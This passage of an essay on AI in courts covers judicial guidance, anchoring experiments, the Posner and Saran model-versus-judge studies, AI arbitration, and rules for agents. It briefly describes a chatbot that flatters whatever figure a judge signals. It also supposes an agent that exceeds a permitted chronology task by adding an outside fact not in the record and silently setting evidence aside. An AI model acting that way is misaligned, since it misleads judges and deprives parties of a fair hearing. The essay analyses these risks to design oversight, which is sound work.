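Quebec's rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The anchoring experiments show that a number seen first can influence judges, but not that judges who commit to a view first resist a number they see later. Nobody in the Los Angeles or Pakistani experiments had to record a view before seeing the AI's answer. The Minnesota trial is the nearest comparison, and its result is mildly discouraging because students who began by working alone produced weaker analysis than those who started with AI. Quebec's rule may therefore protect independence but reduce quality, at least for people who know as little about the subject as a student does.

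A first view can also become an anchor. The judge who has written down £50,000 may dismiss the £15,000 for future distress because it doesn't fit her figure. Chatbots can make this worse. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel, an American judge, warns his colleagues against turning to AI before reviewing the record, but also points out that a tool tends to argue for any conclusion the prompt signals. If a judge types "I intend to award £50,000, is that reasonable?", the chatbot will probably agree. She would learn more by withholding her figure and asking for the best arguments for a higher award and for a lower one.

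Training has better evidence behind it. In Pakistan, judges who had learned to use JudgeGPT for particular tasks asked it fewer open-ended legal questions than judges who took the general course, and used it more to improve text. From the logs, they also appear to have more often made the decision themselves and then asked the tool to carry it out. This is close to the order Quebec's guidance calls for, and it resulted from six evening lectures with practical exercises.

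### Options, quotations and planted errors

Courts could also change what the tool shows. Instead of proposing £80,000, it might list comparable cases with awards from £35,000 to £85,000 and leave the judge to choose a figure. But the figures in the range are also anchors, and someone has to pick the comparable cases. If the list left out three low awards, the middle of the range would move up, and the judge would have no proposed figure to question. Highlighting succeeded in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, which gives some support to tools that point to material without drawing a conclusion from it, but they measured speed and quality, not independence.

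There is more evidence for quotations that lead straight to the file. The Los Angeles assistant used them throughout, and its users caught most of its mistakes. Every student with the assistant also had the quotations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect, but the earlier studies that Worledge and colleagues cite also suggest that quotations help. They work best for facts that the file can settle, such as the date on a photograph, and can't show that £80,000 is too much.

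A court could test how well judges review AI output by planting errors in drafts from closed cases, such as a changed date, a precedent with its outcome reversed or an omitted telephone call, and counting how many the judges catch. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. If a judge caught 15 of 20 planted errors, she would know that she misses about a quarter. If she also caught 12 genuine AI errors in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 16, of which she missed about four. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which takes some care to arrange.

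*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) provides a little survey evidence that encountering errors makes people check more. Among the 380 Indian law students in the study, those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never had. But students who already check carefully may find more fabrications, and people tend to overstate how much they check. Planted errors would at least let judges encounter mistakes without harming a litigant.

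Planting a wrong date in a draft measures automation bias, but measuring anchoring requires planting a wrong figure. A court could give the closed injury case to forty judges, half with a draft proposing £80,000 and half with the same draft proposing £20,000, and ask each for an award. If the first group averaged £60,000 and the second £40,000, the gap between the average awards would be a third of the gap between the proposed figures. The drafts would have influenced the awards even if every judge believed she had reviewed her draft carefully.

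## Whether limits on tasks survive more capable AI

A judge who finds fewer errors in AI drafts over time may be checking less carefully, or the drafts may be improving. If the drafts are improving, only some of the limits in court guidance will lose their justification, depending on why the court set them. Courts often give several reasons for a limit, so it isn't always obvious which limits those are.

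### Limits that depend on quality

Guidance in England and Wales discourages using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots did it badly in 2025. Quebec's courts reserve judging for judges on principle, and CFJC Today quotes them as applying this to generative AI "however sophisticated". These two kinds of reason differ in whether they would still apply to a tool that never made mistakes.

| Limit | Main reason | With an error-free tool |
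|---|---|---|
| No legal analysis by public chatbots (England and Wales) | Poor quality | Lapses |
| Checking every summary against its source (Quebec) | Errors and omissions | Mostly lapses |
| Reading the underlying documents (England and Wales) | The judge's duty to consider the evidence | Remains |
| No draft judgments in AI tools (Quebec) | Secrecy of deliberation | Remains until the court has a secure tool |
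| No outside facts without debate (Quebec) | The parties' right to respond | Remains |
| No AI reasons or outcomes (Quebec) | The judge's office | Remains |

The rule on draft judgments depends on security more than intelligence, so a cleverer public chatbot would leave it in place.

Some arguments that appear to rest on principle depend on how well AI performs. Paar (2026) argues that AI can't take over the judge's role because it lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a conclusion. Researchers could test for each of these abilities, and the argument would fail if a later system had all of them.

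Kyrou (2026), the judge who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, argues that a judge who shares a decision with an AI system acts inconsistently with the oath of office. Unlike his concerns about privacy and unreliability, this objection would apply even to a perfect system. His tribunal's code for non-judicial members goes further than the oath seems to require, because it bars them from asking AI for feedback on reasons they have already written, even though they have made the decision by then. If AI became private and reliable, the tribunal would need another reason for that rule, such as the risk that the reasons gradually change in response to feedback.

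### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

The best-known comparisons of AI with judges come from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran. In *Judge AI* (2026), first released in January 2025, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A trial court had convicted a military commander of helping forces that attacked civilians in the former Yugoslavia. The main issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

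The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The precedent either supported the conviction or went against it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in post-war reconciliation, or unrepentant and contemptuous of the tribunal. A decision-maker who followed the law was supposed to respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 times in each of its four versions. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges. Overall, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and hardly at all to sympathy, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Law students in another experiment had behaved much more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that explicit instructions to consider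 sympathy did not change this. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Calling it "correct" to follow the precedent is too strong, because the precedent was only persuasive and a judge could lawfully reject it. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o to process, so the model worked from its own summaries of that judgment and of the precedent. Nobody knows whether the full text would have changed its decisions.

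### GPT-5 and the car accident

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case and a better model. A passenger is badly hurt when her friend crashes the car, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that sum at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

In half the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires the law of the place of the accident. In the other half, the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The law professors who designed the experiment took this to mean the state where both friends live. The accident always happens in one of the two states and the friends live in the other, so each version has one answer that counted as correct.

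GPT-5 decided the case 200 times and gave the correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment were correct 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy for one of the friends had no clear effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

The 52% figure understates the judges' performance. With each version weighted equally, they followed Wyoming's firm rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard only about 45%. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has just one right answer, because it lets a court weigh several connections with each state. A judge who chose the law of the place where the accident happened may have used discretion the law allowed. The Wyoming results are therefore the fairer comparison. GPT-5 led by 23 percentage points there, though each version had only a few judges.

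Some of the judges may also have been trying to avoid an unfair result. Only 31% applied the Kansas cap, although the supposedly correct answer required it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges disliked compensating a seriously injured woman for only a third of her losses. Legal realists, who think judges respond to justice and policy as well as to rules, might count this in the judges' favour. But a judge who ignores a clear rule because the result seems harsh also denies the defendant the outcome that the law required.

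### How much this proves

The English objection to AI analysis looks out of date for problems like this one. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's short opinions clear and accurate in every case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since.

The experiment doesn't address the objection to AI legal research, because GPT-5 didn't have to do any. It received both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority they cited. A model that is excellent with documents it has been given can still be unreliable from memory. When the researchers asked GPT-5 where the materials came from, to check that it had not seen the experiment in training, it several times confidently named the wrong scholar.

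GPT-5 also did not have to find the facts, which came from an earlier judge's written findings. In the roof case, most of the work is deciding what caused the leak. The law also uses standards such as reasonable care, which, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out, are conceptually harder to apply than rules.

Good results on one legal task also don't carry over to another. The assistant that helped law students review Los Angeles debt cases ran on GPT-4.1 and was usually right. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where the friends lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, so it scored 50%. A court that adopted GPT-4.1 for this work would have made the same mistake in every Wyoming case, whereas human judges make varied mistakes.

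Where the law is open, models can disagree with each other just as consistently. *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can get full compensation. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. GPT-5 was perfectly consistent on a question where lawyers reasonably disagree, so its perfect consistency in the accident case is weaker evidence of good judgment than it first appears.

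Even a model that matched a good judge's result in every case might not adequately replace the judge. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that courts produce only outcomes and justifications. A hearing also gives a litigant the chance to put their case to someone who has to listen, which they may value even if they lose.

### Why lists of tasks may stop working

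An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, such as opening files, running searches and writing documents. Suppose the judge in the roof case tells an agent on Monday evening to prepare the case for hearing. By Tuesday morning it has read the file, drafted six questions for the witnesses and proposed an order that the homeowner pay £6,500.

This is a difficult case for task-based limits, and critics of those limits could argue as follows:

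1. One tool now does many tasks, so a judge can't easily use it only for the permitted ones.
2. An agent chooses its own steps, so the judge may never choose the tasks that the list is meant to govern.
3. Permitted outputs already contain analysis.
4. Nobody can tell afterwards which tasks the AI did.
5. A list of tasks therefore won't keep AI out of the judicial function.

Ordinary software already combines tasks. Kyrou doubts that judges can be sure they aren't using AI by accident, and warns that Copilot's proofreading can change the substance of a text as well as its spelling. If it shortens "the builder may have left a gap" to "the builder left a gap", a judge who accepts the correction has made a new finding. The best reply is that courts can separate the tasks again, as the Superior Court of Québec did when it limited its pilot to "previously identified tasks" and built a narrow tool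 for each. This works as long as judges use only the court's tools, but they lose much of the convenience of a general tool.

Agents pose a bigger problem because they choose their own steps. Suppose a judge asks only for a chronology, which most guidance permits. The agent finds that the witnesses disagree about when it rained, looks up the weather for November and adds the answer. The chronology now includes a fact that isn't in the record. A court could prevent this by limiting what the agent can open and making it stop before any step that isn't on an approved list. It could also log the agent's steps, although no one has a similar record of a law clerk's thinking. But a long job might take two hundred steps, and a judge who had to approve each one would save little time.

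The six questions show how a permitted output can contain analysis. If four are for the builder about the metal strip and none is for the homeowner about his phone call, the agent has already formed a view of where the case is weak. A defender of task lists could reply that a clerk's memo also contains analysis, and that a list only has to prevent the most serious intrusions. This is fairly convincing for questions, because the parties hear them in court and can raise whatever is missing, but less so for a private summary, because nobody can challenge its omissions.

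Excessive reliance on AI is hard to detect, which is a good reason to keep records but doesn't justify abandoning lists of tasks. Detection was already hard when AI invented cases, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would notice an arbitrator's excessive reliance without such obvious errors. Every rule about what judges do in private has this problem. Nobody can detect a judge who secretly looks up customer reviews of a builder in the case, yet the ban still guides honest judges. A test based on AI's effect on the decision is even harder to enforce than a list, because someone would have to prove influence as well as use.

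The argument is much stronger against lists of permitted tasks than against lists of forbidden ones. "Summarising" and "transcription" name software features, and those features keep doing more. Deciding which witness to believe is part of a judge's job, and a new model doesn't change what that task means. A court could reasonably replace its list of approved uses every year or two and leave its list of reserved functions unchanged.

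### Vos and Sumption

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects AI to go well beyond assisting judges. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech he gave in Edinburgh in April, he called it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions (Vos, 2026). He argues that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges, and that people will choose them because they are quicker and cheaper. He cites a French report that recommended considering algorithms in compensation claims, such as those for personal injury.

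Vos says people should give up a human decision only with their "fully informed consent", and only after careful debate and new legislation. He thinks human judges will still be needed for final appeals about basic rights and for developing the law. He also warns that courts with large backlogs may adopt machine decisions without properly considering whether those decisions suit the type of case.

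Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, rejects the idea of machine judges. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argued in June 2026 that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people and their failings. He accepts that AI can help judges work through huge amounts of material, particularly in complex fraud cases. But he thinks judging also depends on impressions and moral and emotional responses, so it can't be reduced to logic.

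Sumption's point about empathy partly depends on how well AI performs. If an AI system could recognise that a frightened witness was telling the truth, he would have to argue that a judge must be able to feel fear, not just recognise it. He does go that far when he calls judging "an inherently human business", but the experiments don't clearly support this view. In the war crimes appeal, judges responded to sympathy even though the law made it irrelevant, and many litigants would prefer a judge who ignored it.

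Vos and Sumption disagree most directly about what the public will accept. Sumption thinks people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human. Vos thinks younger people want quick solutions and don't share older lawyers' hostility to machine decisions. Surveys could help to settle this, but Vos cites none. The views of people who have just lost matter most, because someone who likes the idea of a ten-minute online judgment may feel differently when it costs them £6,500.

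In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner gave another reason for preferring human judges, saying that in a close case he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Greater accuracy can't settle a case when the law supports either result. Citizens also have some influence over who becomes a judge, but almost none over how a company trains its model.

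### Does consent answer the objection?

In private arbitration, parties can already consent to have an AI system draft the decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. The association describes the process in AAA-ICDR (2025). Both parties must opt in. The AI system analyses their submissions, and the parties check that it has understood their arguments. It then prepares a draft award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims.

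This process formally delegates nothing, because a human arbitrator makes the award, but the arbitrator starts from a finished draft and risks anchoring on it. The parties' check is an improvement on a judge's private use of AI, since the builder could point out that the summary omits his phone call. But he confirms only that the system summarized his argument correctly, not that it weighed the argument fairly.

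A start-up offers arbitration with no human arbitrator. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) claim that Arbitrus, the product they are selling, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties, so their consent largely overcomes the non-delegation objection in arbitration. Milo agrees, as long as the consent is informed. A national arbitration law may still require a human arbitrator.

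In court, the builder and the homeowner's consent isn't enough, because the judge's power doesn't come from them. That is presumably why Vos also requires legislation. The two sides could still reach much the same result by contract if they agreed to accept whatever figure an AI system produces, then asked the judge to record it in a consent order. Judges routinely make such orders without deciding who was right, so the judge would not have delegated anything.

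The quality of consent matters more as the human alternative gets worse. Suppose an AI decision takes a day and a hearing takes eleven months. A builder who needs the disputed £9,000 to pay his staff will consent to the AI decision whether or not he trusts the system. Vos himself expects acceptance to become "automatic", which is hard to reconcile with fully informed consent. A company could also put an AI arbitration clause in its standard terms, so that customers agree long before any dispute arises. Consent is most convincing when it is given after the dispute has begun, by someone who could get a human decision in reasonable time.

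### Does a right of appeal answer it?

Another proposal would let AI decide low-value claims and give the loser an appeal to a judge. Vos's vision is close to this, with machines deciding routine cases and human judges hearing final appeals. *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* (So, 2026) reports that he made a similar suggestion in February about which disputes would go to AI first.

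If a judge has no power to let AI decide the roof case, the builder's right to appeal doesn't create that power. A legislature could create it, but would have to respect any constitutional right to a court.

The kind of appeal matters for that right. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a body that is not a proper tribunal may make the first decision if a court with full jurisdiction can then review it. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights applied this principle to the discipline of doctors. An appeal in which a judge rehears the roof case in full would probably qualify, because the builder would get a human decision on both the facts and the law. An appeal limited to legal errors probably would not, because no judge would reconsider the AI system's decision about what caused the leak.

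Even a full rehearing helps only those who ask for one. Suppose AI decides 1,000 small claims and gets 50 wrong. If one in five of the people it wronged appeals, a judge can correct at most ten mistakes. An appeal therefore can't be the main protection against error, particularly if it carries a fee. Courts would do better to recheck a random sample of AI decisions, including ones that nobody challenged. Human judges also make errors that nobody appeals, so this example doesn't show that AI would do worse.

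### Other rules for the same agent

If lists of permitted tasks will become outdated, courts need a replacement. The agent that read the roof file, drafted questions and proposed an order is a useful test case because it did all three on one instruction.

Quebec's effect test clearly rules out the proposed order, because the order determines the outcome. The questions probably fail too, since the agent had to decide which facts mattered. The agent could still search the file for passages or prepare a neutral summary. This test should hold up well as AI improves, but an agent may affect the outcome partway through its work. If it set the homeowner's emails aside as unimportant at step twelve, every later step would reflect that choice, and the judge might never know.

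Limits based on stakes, like those CEPEJ suggests, would give the agent more freedom in small or routine cases. The roof case is hard to classify this way because £9,000 is a small claim to a court but possibly a year's savings to the homeowner. Stakes are a sensible guide to how much checking a court should require, but not to whether the judge has made the decision, which she must do even in a small case.

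A rule on sequence, such as Quebec's advice to analyse the case first, would delay the agent's work but allow almost all of it. The judge would write her own questions before seeing the agent's, and record her findings and result before asking for a draft order. Better AI doesn't weaken this rule, because the judge still forms her view first and can then benefit from a good suggestion. The main drawback is lost time. The agent's overnight preparation is valuable largely because it comes before the judge's own work, when the rule forbids most of it.

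Logs would make the other rules easier to enforce. In the roof case, a log could contain the judge's instructions, the documents the agent opened, its searches and every draft, with times. An appeal court could then see whether the proposed order existed before the judge's first note. The log should record the agent's actions more than its explanations, because Posner warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Courts would also have to protect the secrecy of deliberation, perhaps by sealing the log and letting an appeal court open it only when there is real evidence that the judge delegated the decision.

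Courts can build some of these limits into the tools they approve. A court could disable web access, mark every document that the agent didn't use and lock the drafting function until the judge had entered her findings. The Superior Court of Québec set up its pilot partly because several judges were already using AI without supervision. A good official tool gives judges less reason to do that, but it can't stop them from opening a public chatbot on their phones.

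Choosing a model also becomes a decision about law. If a court's technology department replaces one model with another, and the two differ as widely as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did on breaking contracts, the suggestions given to every judge in that court could change at once. Courts should therefore test models on disputed legal questions as well as on accuracy, publish the results, and have judges approve any replacement.

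No single rule is enough, but a court could combine them for the roof case without much difficulty. The judge would read the file on Monday and write four questions. The agent would then show her, with quotations, any argument her questions didn't cover, and she might add a question about the phone call. After the hearing, she would enter her findings and the figure of £6,500 to unlock the drafting function. The log would record the order of these steps. For an undisputed debt of £300, the court might reasonably require only that the judge read the two-page file and decide that the money is owed before letting the agent write the order.
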